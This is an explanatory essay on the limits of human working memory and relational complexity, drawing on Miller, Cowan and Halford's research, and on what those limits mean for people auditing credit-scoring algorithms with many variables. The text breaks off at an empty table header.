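# How many variables a person can weigh at once, and what that means for auditing algorithms

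## What does it mean to understand a decision with many variables?

Working memory is the limited mental store that holds information while a person uses it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Psychologists have tried to measure its size since the 1950s, and the popular figure is about seven items, sometimes stretched to nine. Many decisions depend on more than that. A bank deciding whether to lend may use twenty facts about an applicant, and a computer program making the same decision may use thousands. People still have to check such programs, because they make mistakes that cost applicants money. The practical question is whether a person can understand and check a decision that depends on more facts than they can keep in mind.

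A variable is one quantity or attribute that a decision depends on, such as income. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a "feature", and psychologists who study judgement usually call it a "cue". Items in working memory are a little harder to define, because knowledge changes what counts as one item. A chunk is a group of elements that a person's knowledge lets them hold as a single unit. A small child holds the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as four items, while most adults can hold them as one date. An experienced loan officer might likewise hold missed payments, full credit cards and several recent loan applications as one chunk, an overstretched borrower.

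### A lender's rule

The points in the table below come from an illustrative scorecard in *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a 2018 white paper by the credit-scoring company FICO. A scorecard is a list of variables with points for each range of values.

| Length of credit history | Points | Share of card limit in use | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 12 | Under 6% | 65 |
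| 12–23 months | 35 | 7–19% | 50 |
| 24–47 months | 60 | 20–49% | 45 |
| 48 months or more | 75 | 50–89% | 25 |
| | | 90% or more | 15 |

Suppose a lender uses only these two variables, adds up the points and approves anyone who reaches 100, a cut-off invented for this example. An applicant with 30 months of credit history who is using 55% of her card limit gets 60 + 25 = 85 points, so the lender refuses her.

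A lender that wants more information could add three further variables from FICO's illustration: the time since the last serious missed payment, the number of recent credit enquiries and the number of bank cards. Adding annual income, total card limit, debt-collection accounts, the size of the loan and years in the current job would bring the total to ten. A typical FICO scorecard has between 12 and 20 variables, and the machine-learning models that the company built for comparison used thousands of characteristics from credit records.

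### Four abilities that go by one name

Someone who claims to understand the two-variable rule could mean at least four things. They might be able to name the variables that matter, which are credit history and card use but not, for example, postcode. They might be able to predict the output for a given applicant. Researchers call this simulation, and anyone who can add can do it with the table. They might be able to say what change would alter the output. For example, the refused applicant could get 105 points by bringing her card use below half the limit, or exactly 100 by waiting until her history reaches 48 months. Finally, they might be able to notice when the output is wrong.

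Noticing a wrong output differs from the other three because an output can be wrong in two ways. The inputs may be wrong. If a clerk typed 3 months instead of 30, anyone who knows the facts and the rule can find the mistake by redoing the sum. The rule itself may also be bad. The two-variable rule ignores income, so the lender would refuse a surgeon with a new credit file as readily as a student with one. Redoing the sum won't reveal that problem, because noticing it requires some idea of a good lending decision that comes from outside the rule.

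Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave the standard definitions of simulation and the search for a change in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what to change to get a different one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still tests users on both tasks. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton described a stricter standard, under which a person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He did not specify how long is reasonable, but said that human limits confine the range to several orders of magnitude.

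Error detection has a less settled definition. In a verification task in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants checked whether a recommendation for a fictional alien fitted the alien's stated preferences. This tests whether people can catch a misapplied rule but not a bad one.

The best evidence that people can have one of these abilities without another is a lending experiment from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five hypothetical credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision, and paid them for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge it. One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. Three other groups saw which variables the algorithm used and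 how important each one was, and one of these groups also saw the exact decision rule.

The extra information helped people name the variable that mattered most. In the first group, 67% did so, compared with 83% to 85% in the others. But the extra information made people less likely to challenge a case in which the algorithm had wrongly refused someone because it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. In the first group, 51% challenged that refusal, compared with 31% to 40% in the other groups. The share was lowest, at about 31%, among people who had the exact rule. About 85% of these people named the top variable, so at least 54% named it but didn't challenge the refusal. They were also slightly more confident than the first group in their ability to challenge a wrong decision.

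However, the experiment counted a decision as "wrong" when it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment, and participants could not look up that prediction. When the error was a false entry in the applicant's data, which they could check, more than 90% of every group caught it.

A smaller trial by Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, measured three of the four abilities. It gave 271 people restaurant ratings from five imaginary friends. A system used these ratings to pick one restaurant by a fixed rule, such as the highest total rating. Depending on the explanation people saw, their average accuracy was 0.73 to 0.81 at predicting the system's choice, 0.52 to 0.54 at finding a change that would alter it, and 0.82 to 0.91 at spotting a wrong recommendation.

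The raw scores don't prove that errors are the easiest thing to spot, because the error questions were yes-or-no, so guessing alone scores 0.5, while the other questions had four or more options. A rough correction for guessing, assuming four options for those other questions, puts people who saw no explanation at about 0.64 for prediction, 0.64 for error detection and 0.36 for finding a change. Finding a change remains clearly harder than the other two tasks.

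Waterschoot and colleagues suspect that finding a change is hard because people must run several predictions in a row. This fits the average times, which were 112 to 114 seconds for each question about finding a change and 48 to 59 seconds for a prediction. In the 2019 study *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, people spent much less time on "what if" questions than on simulating a whole model, but this doesn't contradict the explanation, because judging a change that someone else proposes is easier than finding one. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), for example, users see the new inputs and say only whether the output will fall. A refused borrower usually has to find the change herself.

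### Counting what there is to know

The lender's rule is an additive model, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable. In the simplest version, each variable has one weight, so going from two variables to ten adds eight weights to learn.

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Each of n variables can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise interactions. The number of possible different applicants grows even faster. If every variable is a yes-or-no question, each new question doubles that number, so n questions allow 2^n different applicants.

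| Variables | Weights in an additive rule | Possible pairs | Yes-or-no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

At ten seconds a case, a person could go through the 1,024 cases in just under three hours. The million cases of the twenty-variable rule would take 364 eight-hour days.

Interactions can also involve more than two variables, and the number involved is the interaction's order. A rule with three variables can have one constant, three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. That makes eight numbers, the same as the number of cases, and the two counts match for any number of variables. An unrestricted rule can therefore need as many numbers as there are cases, and learning it is then no easier than memorising every answer. These counts are maximums, and a real rule may contain only a few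 of the possible interactions.

### Reading a rule one variable at a time

Under the lender's additive rule, cutting card use from 55% of the limit to just under half adds 20 points for everybody, whatever their credit history, income or job. A person can therefore study one variable at a time, keeping only that variable and a running total in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists this property, decomposability, separately from the ability to simulate a whole model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the ability to simulate with a question about a formula's output, and decomposability with a question about how the formula behaves as a single variable moves within a range.

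Suppose the lender now decides that heavy card use is a worse sign in someone new to credit, and makes the same step worth 40 points to people with under two years of history. "What is it worth to cut my card use?" no longer has one answer. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the general form of such a model:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<q} f_{j,q}(x_j, x_q)$$

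The first sum adds up each variable's separate contribution, and each term in the second sum depends on two variables together. A reader can still see how a single pair interacts by laying it out in a small table. A three-way interaction needs a separate table for each value of the third variable, and experiments on how many variables people can relate at once suggest that this becomes hard very quickly.

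Real credit scores contain interactions of this sort. FICO used 13 scorecards for one version of its score, for groups such as people with short histories and people with serious past defaults, so the points for a given variable can depend on the group. FICO also simulated people paying off credit card debt. This lowered the score for 9.2% of consumer records under a machine-learning model without constraints, and for none under FICO's own scorecards. FICO has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the scorecards. Some of the drops could also have occurred without any interaction, if the effect of a single variable changed direction over its range. Still, the rule that paying off debt raises your score held for most people under that model, but not for everyone.

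Even when a rule adds up points for each variable, a variable's effect on the decision can depend on the others. The 20 points for lower card use change the lender's decision only for applicants with 24 to 47 months of history. Those with less history fall short of 100 even with the points, and those with more reach it without them. In logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, a variable's effect on the probability of default also depends on the other variables. Schwartz and colleagues explain that a one-unit rise in a variable multiplies the odds of default by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, a 10% risk becomes about 18%, while a 50% risk becomes about 67%. Someone who can read every weight may therefore still need to consider all the variables together to say what would change a particular decision.

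### The claim to be tested

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of whether an automated system does what it should, by someone able to report faults. Broussard (2023), in *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, presents it as a way to reduce bias and to prevent or repair harm. An auditor's job is to notice wrong outputs, and the other three abilities matter to the extent that they help the auditor do so.

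Tim Miller (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a programmer can easily combine a million variables in one decision, but that a reason with more than five to seven of them overloads working memory. The popular version of this argument raises the limit to seven to nine items and adds that it prevents people from understanding, and so from auditing, decisions with many variables. That claim depends on four assumptions: the number is right, each variable takes up one place in memory, understanding a decision requires holding all its variables in mind at once, and an audit requires that kind of understanding.

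## How many items can working memory hold?

The popular figure of seven comes from a 1955 lecture by George Miller, a Harvard psychologist. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), Miller described two separate limits, both near seven, and doubted that they had the same cause.

### Two limits near seven

One limit concerned absolute judgement, which means identifying a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time from a set that differed only in pitch, and had to give its assigned number. They never confused the tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen.

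Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely options, so b bits are enough to choose among 2^b options. However many tones the experimenters used, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, so a listener could reliably sort pitches into about six classes (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). People managed about five classes for loudness and four for saltiness, but at least ten for the position of a pointer on a line. The mean across all the variables he had data for was 2.6 bits.

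This limit applies to how finely people can grade one variable, not to how many variables they can consider. On the second question, Miller cited another experiment, in which listeners rated each tone on six variables at once, including pitch, loudness and duration. Each variable had five possible values. The listeners' answers carried 7.2 bits in total, enough to tell about 150 kinds of tone apart. That averages 1.2 bits per variable, compared with 2.3 if they had made no mistakes. Miller concluded that adding variables increases the total information people take in but makes them less accurate about each one. He also guessed that people can perceive around ten variables at once, though he said no objective evidence supported this guess. It is the closest he came to the popular claim about decisions.

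The other limit was memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat in order straight after hearing it. Span depends mostly on the number of items, although Miller first expected it to depend on bits, as the first limit did. He introduced the term "chunk" for the items that count toward it. People can usually repeat seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or about 23 bits in total. If memory held a fixed 23 bits, people could repeat only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, because each word carries about 10 bits, but they managed about five. They could also repeat 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but they managed only about nine.

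Miller called it a fundamental mistake to treat absolute judgement and memory span as one process, because the first is limited by bits and the second by chunks. He ended by suspecting that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Miller's title was partly a joke. According to Cowan, Morey and Chen, in *The Legend of the Magical Number Seven*, he had to fill an hour with two unrelated lines of research and used the number to tie them together.

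### What "seven to nine" gets wrong

Miller's range of seven plus or minus two is five to nine, so "seven to nine" covers only the upper half. The span was nine for binary digits, the simplest material he considered, but five for unrelated words, which are probably a better comparison for facts about a loan applicant.

The larger problem is that span doesn't directly measure how many items working memory can hold. Researchers usually define it as the list length at which a person recalls half the lists correctly, so someone with a span of seven often fails on lists of seven. In 1975 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed measuring instead how many items people recall almost without error, which was about three.

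People also recall more items in a span test by rehearsing them (saying them over silently) and by grouping them into chunks, as when someone learns a seven-digit phone number as three digits and then four. Rehearsal would explain why people recall fewer words when the words take longer to say. That effect is hard to explain if memory has seven places and each word takes one.

A 1999 experiment by the psychologist Nelson Cowan and his colleagues gives a sense of how much rehearsing and grouping add to recall. Participants played a rhyme-matching computer game while a voice read out digits they were supposed to ignore. Occasionally the game stopped one second after the last digit began, and they had to report the list. They could still recover digits from their brief memory of the sound, but they had had no reason to rehearse or group them while playing. In a comparison condition, they listened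 to the digits normally.

| Group | Digits in correct position, attended | Digits in correct position, ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 35 adults | 5.43 | 3.51 |
| 26 fourth-grade children | 4.31 | 2.99 |
| 24 first-grade children | 3.48 | 2.34 |

The adults recalled almost two more digits from lists they attended to than from lists they ignored. The number they recalled from attended lists also rose with the length of the list. The number from ignored lists stayed at about 3.5, as one would expect if the memory store had a fixed size.

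### The case for three to five

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered results from many kinds of experiment and argued that working memory holds three to five chunks on average. Researchers can observe this limit only when they can identify the chunks, and he gave four conditions under which they can do so.

1. *Too much information arrives at once.* George Sperling flashed arrays of letters for about a twentieth of a second in a study from 1960, which left no time to rehearse or group them. People could write down about four letters, whatever the size or arrangement of the array.
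2. *The experimenter blocks rehearsal and grouping.* For example, participants repeat a single word aloud while they take in the list.
3. *Performance changes abruptly at a certain number.* People can say how many dots are on a screen almost instantly when there are up to about four, and have to count when there are more. Miller had put this break at about six.
4. *The limit has side effects elsewhere.* When people name as many members of a category as they can, such as fruits, the names tend to come in bursts of about four.

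These conditions may select for low numbers, since Cowan excluded the procedures in which people do better. A later experiment by Cowan and two colleagues partly addresses this objection by letting people form chunks and then counting them. Participants trained on pairs of words, such as "brick" and "hat", and were then tested on eight-word lists made up of such pairs. People recalled more words when they had trained more on the pairs, but the number of chunks they recalled, counting a learned pair as one, stayed at about three and a half. Few other experiments have tested the limit in this way, and the chapter treats the question as undecided.

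Cowan proposes that only the focus of attention has a fixed capacity, and that anything a person deliberately recalls has to pass through it. If so, a demanding memory task with sounds should interfere with one that uses pictures. In one experiment, people remembered fewer coloured squares while reciting seven random digits, but not while reciting their own phone number. This fits Cowan's proposal, because reciting a familiar number takes just as much speaking but no room in working memory. But another study found considerably less interference between digits and pictures, and favoured separate stores for different kinds of material.

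The figure of four also applies only when people are storing items and doing nothing else with them. Cowan excluded tasks in which people must keep updating or calculating, because intermediate results use up some of the same capacity. One such task, comparing each item in a series with the one three places back, is hard even though it involves only three items. Someone working through a loan decision in their head may therefore have room for fewer than four facts about the applicant.

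Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, kept the same range but specified young adults and "meaningful items". Other researchers get higher numbers. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list estimates of five, 6.4 and 6.5, and describe a rival tradition, associated with Juan Pascual-Leone, in which adults typically score between six and seven. Pascual-Leone objects that Cowan counts the facts people hold but not the procedures they are applying to those facts, which also need attention. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tests give people enough time to rehearse and group items.

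Morra and colleagues gave the same people Pascual-Leone's test and Cowan's. The scores were correlated, which suggests that both tests draw on the same capacity, but the average was one unit higher on Pascual-Leone's test than on a brief version of Cowan's. They conclude that people doing Cowan's test use one unit of capacity on the procedure itself. Giving people five seconds to look at the display, instead of 0.12, also raised their scores on Cowan's test, as Cowan would have expected. Part of the gap between the estimates of four and seven may therefore come from disagreement about what to count.

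### Estimating capacity from coloured squares

Cowan's test is a version of the change-detection task, one of the main sources of evidence for a limit near four. In the original experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed participants one to twelve coloured squares for 0.1 seconds. After a 0.9-second blank, participants saw a second display that was either identical or had one square in a new colour, and said whether anything had changed. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.

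Raw accuracy overstates memory, because someone who remembers nothing can be right half the time by guessing. In his reply to critics of the 2001 article, Cowan gave a formula that corrects for guessing. It applies when the second display marks one square and the person says whether that square has changed. Let N be the number of squares, K the number the person holds, H the hit rate (how often they report a change when there was one) and F the false-alarm rate (how often they report a change when there was none).

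The marked square is one of those in memory with probability K/N, and the person then answers correctly. Otherwise they guess, and say "changed" with some probability g. This gives

$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)g \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)g$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guessing term and leaves H − F = K/N, so

$$K = N(H - F)$$

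Suppose someone sees eight squares, notices 75% of changes and reports a change on 25% of the trials where nothing changed. Then K = 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4. They know the answer on half the trials and guess on the other half. Studies of young adults often find an average K between 3 and 4, although Morra and colleagues also list several averages between 4.9 and 5.8.

The formula has some known faults. K can't exceed N, so a test with three squares can't reveal a capacity of five. K is negative if someone has more false alarms than hits. The formula also doesn't account for lapses in attention. If the person in the example stopped watching on one trial in ten and guessed each answer equally often on those trials, H would fall to 0.725 and F would rise to 0.275, and the estimate would drop to 3.6 with no change in memory. Richard Morey's alternative method deals with lapses by estimating capacity,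 attention and guessing separately.

A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes people either remember a square or know nothing about it. Someone with a vague impression of all eight squares, good enough to be right three times out of four, would produce the same hit and false-alarm rates as someone who remembered four squares and guessed on the rest. K would still be 4, but it would not be the number of squares the person remembered.

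### Slots or a shared resource

The assumption behind K, often called the slot model, is that memory has a few places and an item either gets one or is lost. In the main rival model, working memory is a continuous resource that people spread over everything they are trying to remember. They can then hold any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows. Paul Bays and Masud Husain argued for this view in *Dynamic shifts of limited working memory resources in human vision* (2008), and developed it with Wei Ji Ma in *Changing concepts of working memory* (2014).

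Yes-or-no questions about large colour changes can't easily distinguish the two accounts, so researchers measure the size of people's errors. Bays and Husain asked people to judge which way an item had moved or turned between two displays. Precision fell steadily as the number of items increased, starting with the second item, with no sudden drop at four. This counts against a simple slot model, in which people should remember two items as precisely as one. Bays and Husain also found that people remembered an item more precisely when they attended to it, but remembered the others less precisely.

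Weiwei Zhang and Luck reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They asked people to pick the remembered colour of a square from a continuous colour wheel. With six squares, the answers looked like a mixture of fairly accurate memories and random guesses, and the memories were about as accurate as with three squares. If people had been spreading a resource over all six, their memories should have been less accurate and they should not have needed to guess at random.

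The comparison depends heavily on which versions of the two theories are tested. In *Factorial comparison of working memory models* (2014), Ronald van den Berg, Edward Awh and Ma tested 32 models on data from ten experiments. In the models that fitted best, precision was continuous and varied from item to item and from trial to trial. The number of items remembered also varied, averaging 6.4 in the best model, which is the source of that figure in Morra and colleagues' list. These results are strong evidence against a fixed set of identical slots, but weaker evidence against there being any limit on the number of items, because in the best model people still sometimes retained nothing about an item.

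A third possibility is that the limit applies to the links between items, not to the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested one word at random. People made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely chose one that had not been on it. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one assuming that memory is all-or-nothing and the other that it varies continuously in strength. Under both models, longer lists impaired memory for which word went where, but not memory for the words.

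The results of the experiment with ignored digits hint at the same thing. When Cowan and his colleagues gave credit for a digit in any position, adults scored over 90% on lists of four to six digits, and the fixed limit of about 3.5 disappeared. Some of this was luck, because no digit appeared twice in a list and guessing gets easier as lists get longer. But if Oberauer is right, a person trying to remember ten facts about a borrower may keep most of the numbers and lose track of which is which. They might recall a 30 and a 55, for example, without being sure which was months of credit history and which was the percentage of the card limit in use.

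Researchers had not settled the dispute by 2024. Morra and colleagues wrote that researchers debated how to define and measure the limit, and they listed the resource account among the current alternatives, though they used countable units themselves. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* repeated the figure of three to five in its account of a meeting in November 2024, but Cowan's work had inspired the meeting, so this is weak evidence of opinion in the field.

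Which theory is right matters less for everyday decisions than for psychology. Under both, people lose information as the number of items grows and cannot hold a dozen unrelated facts accurately. But if the resource theory is right, no number of items is small enough to avoid some loss. Even a third or fourth variable makes memory somewhat less precise, although this may be harmless when a rough value is enough, such as whether a borrower's card use is high or low.

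### Differences between people

The average is about four, but people vary a lot. In the experiment with ignored digits, adults recalled from about two to almost six digits. The standard deviation was 0.94, so an adult one standard deviation below the mean recalled about 2.6 digits, fewer than the average fourth-grader (a child of nine or ten). The high scorers don't seem to have cheated by listening to the digits. If they had, they should have recalled more from longer lists and responded more slowly in the rhyming game, and neither happened.

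Luck and Vogel's participants had estimated capacities between 2.2 and 4.7 squares, which is similar to the range from a very different test. Luck also told Cowan about a graduate student who spent months on such tasks and reached a capacity of about six. This one case is weak evidence that training enlarges memory in general, since the student may only have become good at remembering coloured squares.

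Capacity grows during childhood. First-graders recalled 2.3 of the ignored digits, fourth-graders 3.0 and adults 3.5. In Pascual-Leone's theory, capacity rises more steeply, from one unit at about age three to perhaps seven in adolescence, but his units include procedures as well as facts. Capacity declines in old age, according to studies that Cowan and colleagues cite. An explanation that a 25-year-old test participant can keep in mind may therefore be too long for some of the people who receive it.

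### When the limit applies

Four chunks is an estimate of how much people can hold in mind at once without external aids. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stayed in view during the test, because people could look at it again to refresh their memory. A loan officer with the application on her desk is in the situation he excluded. If she also has a ten-variable scorecard in front of her, she never needs to remember more than two or three things at a time.

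The estimate also doesn't limit how much people can learn. Miller pointed out that people can identify any one of several thousand words, and experts can pack far more into each chunk than beginners. A bank employee who uses the same twenty variables every day will know them all by heart, even though she can't think about all twenty at once.

The popular claim therefore starts from a number that is probably too high. But if understanding a ten-variable rule required holding all ten variables in mind at once, a limit of four would rule it out even more firmly than a limit of seven or nine. Whether understanding the rule requires this depends on how many variables a person has to combine in a single step.

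## How many variables can a person relate at once?

A loan officer can remember four facts about an applicant without relating any of them. She may know that he has 30 months of credit history, uses 55% of his card limit, earns £28,000 and rents his home. To decide whether heavy card use matters more when a credit history is that short, she has to relate the first two facts. Understanding a decision rule requires seeing such connections, so it depends on how many variables a person can relate as well as how many they can remember.

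Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that the number of variables people can relate limits thinking more than the number of items they can store. They cite a 1986 experiment that separates the two. Adults read two statements, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan", and then judged whether a third statement fitted them. In a control task, the second statement was about different people ("Peter is smarter than Stan"), so there was nothing to combine. Participants also had to say "beep" when they heard a tone, and a slow response meant that the reading was taking up more of their attention. Their responses slowed during the second statement when they had to combine it with the first, but not in the control task. The control task mentioned four people instead of three, so relating three names seems to have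 taken more effort than storing four.

### Counting the variables in one step

Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must relate in a single step of thought. Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his co-authors name relations by that number. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Relation | Simple example | Choosing a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Unary (one variable) | A dog is big | The restaurant is expensive |
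| Binary (two) | A whale is bigger than a dolphin | The choice depends on how much money the diner has |
| Ternary (three) | Two people love the same third person | It also depends on how important the occasion is, which matters more to a diner with plenty of money |
| Quaternary (four) | Two fractions are equal, such as 4/8 and 3/6 | It also depends on hunger, which makes diners spend more unless they are really poor |

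The outcome counts as a variable here. Money and the importance of the occasion are two influences, and the choice of restaurant makes three.

A task is as complex as its hardest step when done by the easiest method available to people. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each one is simple, so the task has low relational complexity however many peas there are.

Some relations look more complex than they are. Halford and colleagues test for this by splitting a relation into smaller ones, recombining them and checking whether the result matches the original. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts seem to relate three variables (person, game and place). But a list of who played what and a list of which game was played where are enough to recover all three facts, so a person never has to relate more than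 two variables at once. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The two lists would then wrongly imply that John played soccer at the school. The place now depends on the person and the game together, so a person has to relate all three variables at once.

The lender's additive scorecard is easy to split into additions that each relate only three variables: the total so far, the points for the next variable and the new total. A scorecard with ten variables needs nine additions, which take longer than one but are no harder at any step. A person can therefore follow an additive rule with far more variables than they could hold in mind at once. Variables that interact can't be split up this way.

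### Where the limit of four came from

Halford and colleagues proposed that adults can process one relation among four variables at a time. They called this a soft limit, meaning that it varies between people and that performance gets worse beyond it without failing completely.

They reached the figure of four partly by analogy. They argued that a variable in a relation is like a chunk, since both are separate units that can carry any amount of information, and then took the figure from studies of how many chunks people can process. Their estimate therefore depends partly on the evidence for a memory limit near four. If relating a variable takes more capacity than storing a chunk, as the "beep" experiment suggests, the true limit could be lower.

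They also offered a possible explanation based on artificial neural networks. In the kind of network they favoured, a relation between k variables needs about n^(k+1) units, where n is the number of units that represent each item. If n is 10, a binary relation takes 1,000 units, a quaternary relation takes 100,000 and a relation between five variables takes a million. This would explain why each extra variable adds so much more difficulty than the last. But the brain may not work like this network, and they acknowledged a rival model that could relate up to ten items if some confusion between them were acceptable.

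Sentences provide more direct evidence. "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed" is grammatical, but most people can't say who did what. It has five roles (who liked, who was liked, who watched, who was watched and who laughed), and the reader can't work them out one at a time. In a study by Andrews and Halford, people judged some sentences with four or five roles incomprehensible, but none with fewer. Sentences with five roles received 88% of those judgements, and nearly all of these were nested like the clown sentence. "The actor liked the teacher who watched the clown who laughed" has the same five roles and the same meaning, but a reader can deal with one clause before starting the next. Both sentences contain the same information, so the difficulty must come from having to process so much of it together.

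### A loan rule that gets harder

In the lender's two-way interaction, newcomers (people with under two years of credit history) gained 40 points for cutting heavy card use, while everyone else gained 20. Adding more variables, again with invented numbers, makes the rule harder to grasp.

With a three-way interaction, income matters too. Newcomers get 50 points if their income is irregular and 30 if it is steady, while everyone else still gets 20. Newcomers therefore gain 30 points more than everyone else if their income is irregular, but only 10 more if it is steady. A fairly simple sentence can still describe the pattern: cutting card use helps newcomers more, especially if their income is irregular.

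With a four-way interaction, the points also depend on the size of the loan.

| Loan | Income | Points gained, under two years of history | Points gained, two years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Steady | 30 | 20 |
| Small | Irregular | 50 | 20 |
| Large | Steady | 35 | 20 |
| Large | Irregular | 70 | 25 |

To say how the size of the loan changes the pattern, a person has to compare differences between differences. For small loans, an irregular income raises the newcomers' advantage by (50 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 20 points. For large loans, the increase is (70 − 25) − (35 − 20) = 30 points. So an irregular income increases the extra benefit that newcomers get from cutting their card use, and the increase is bigger when the loan is large. That sentence is correct, but its meaning is hard to keep in mind, even though some of the subtraction has already been done. Each entry in the table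 is the difference between a score with heavy card use and a score with lighter use. Someone starting from the scores themselves would have sixteen numbers to compare.

Looking up one applicant is still easy. A newcomer with an irregular income who wants a large loan would gain 70 points. Judging whether the rule makes sense is harder, because it requires grasping the general pattern.

### The 2005 experiment

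Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested the limit with problems much like this one. Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, and participants had to complete a partial description to match the graph. The interactions ranged from two-way to five-way, and every variable had two values. In one two-way problem, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and how strongly they did so depended on whether the cakes were chocolate or carrot.

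A four-way interaction needs 16 bars and a three-way interaction only 8, so people might do worse on the four-way problem simply because there is more to look at. To control for this, the researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, which together also had 16 bars and about as much text. They compared three-way problems with pairs of two-way problems in the same way.

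Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, reports that the confidence ratings people gave after each problem were also lower for four-way problems than three-way ones. This suggests that people had some sense of when a problem was too hard for them. Some said they "kept losing information". In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford quotes another who said that "everything fell apart" at the four-way level and that they had to go back.

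The researchers concluded that people can process at most four variables together. This number depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. The 1998 paper counted it, so a three-way interaction related four variables and a four-way interaction related five. That paper also reported a poll asking 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The authors took the most common answer, three-way, as support for a limit of four variables.

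The 2005 paper counts a four-way interaction as four variables because its descriptions encouraged people to treat the difference between two bars as one thing, such as a preference for fresh cakes, which leaves no separate outcome to count. Both papers arrive at a limit of four, but this means a four-way interaction in the 2005 paper and a three-way interaction in the other paper. Counting only the inputs is clearer for someone reading a loan rule. Experienced people do noticeably worse once the effect of one input depends on three others, and they can only guess when it depends on four.

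### Other explanations for the drop

Thirty people is a small sample. They were also unusually well prepared, so most borrowers would probably do worse on the same problems. But even researchers seldom have to interpret a five-way interaction, so some of the drop may be due to lack of practice.

The lack of practice was partly deliberate. The researchers chose unfamiliar problems so that people couldn't use chunks they had already learned. The result is therefore a better measure of basic capacity but a worse guide to experienced people at work. In a University of Queensland news item (1998), Halford applied the limit to operators and decision makers who have the necessary knowledge but must integrate too much information in one decision. The experiment doesn't test that claim directly, because someone who has made thousands of lending decisions may have learned to treat several variables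 as one.

The format may also have made the problems harder. According to *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013), tables are at least as good as graphs for reading off single values, but graphs are often better for seeing relationships. Earlier research cited in *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012) found that people interpret the same two-way interaction differently in bar graphs and line graphs. This is less of a worry for Halford's participants, because *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* (Peebles and Ali, 2015) found that the type of graph affected experts less than novices. But that study used only two-way interactions, so the type of graph could still matter for higher-order ones.

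The wording is harder to rule out as a source of difficulty. A description of a four-way interaction has to refer to a difference between differences, and the study of sentences about clowns and teachers shows that people struggle with nested language. Descriptions with the same amount of text can still differ in how deeply they are nested. Some people may have understood the pattern in the bars but not the sentence describing it.

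It is also unclear whether people related the variables all at once, as Halford's theory requires. They might have compared two bars at a time and tried to remember each result. A four-way problem produces more of these intermediate results than a three-way problem, so the limit could be on how many results people can remember. The participants' remarks about losing information and having to go back fit this explanation at least as well as Halford's.

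### What people miss in a graph with four bars

Some evidence that people make comparisons one at a time comes from much simpler graphs. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people bar graphs, most with only four bars, that each contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. People knew the topic and had seen the labels before they looked at the bars for 15 seconds, trying to remember at least two interesting patterns.

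By most estimates, people can hold four bars in mind, but four bars form six pairs. The researchers made two versions of each graph, one with the two important bars close together and one with them further apart. Afterwards, they described the improbable pattern and asked people whether they had noticed it.

| Improbable pattern | Missed it, bars apart | Missed it, bars together |
|---|---|---|
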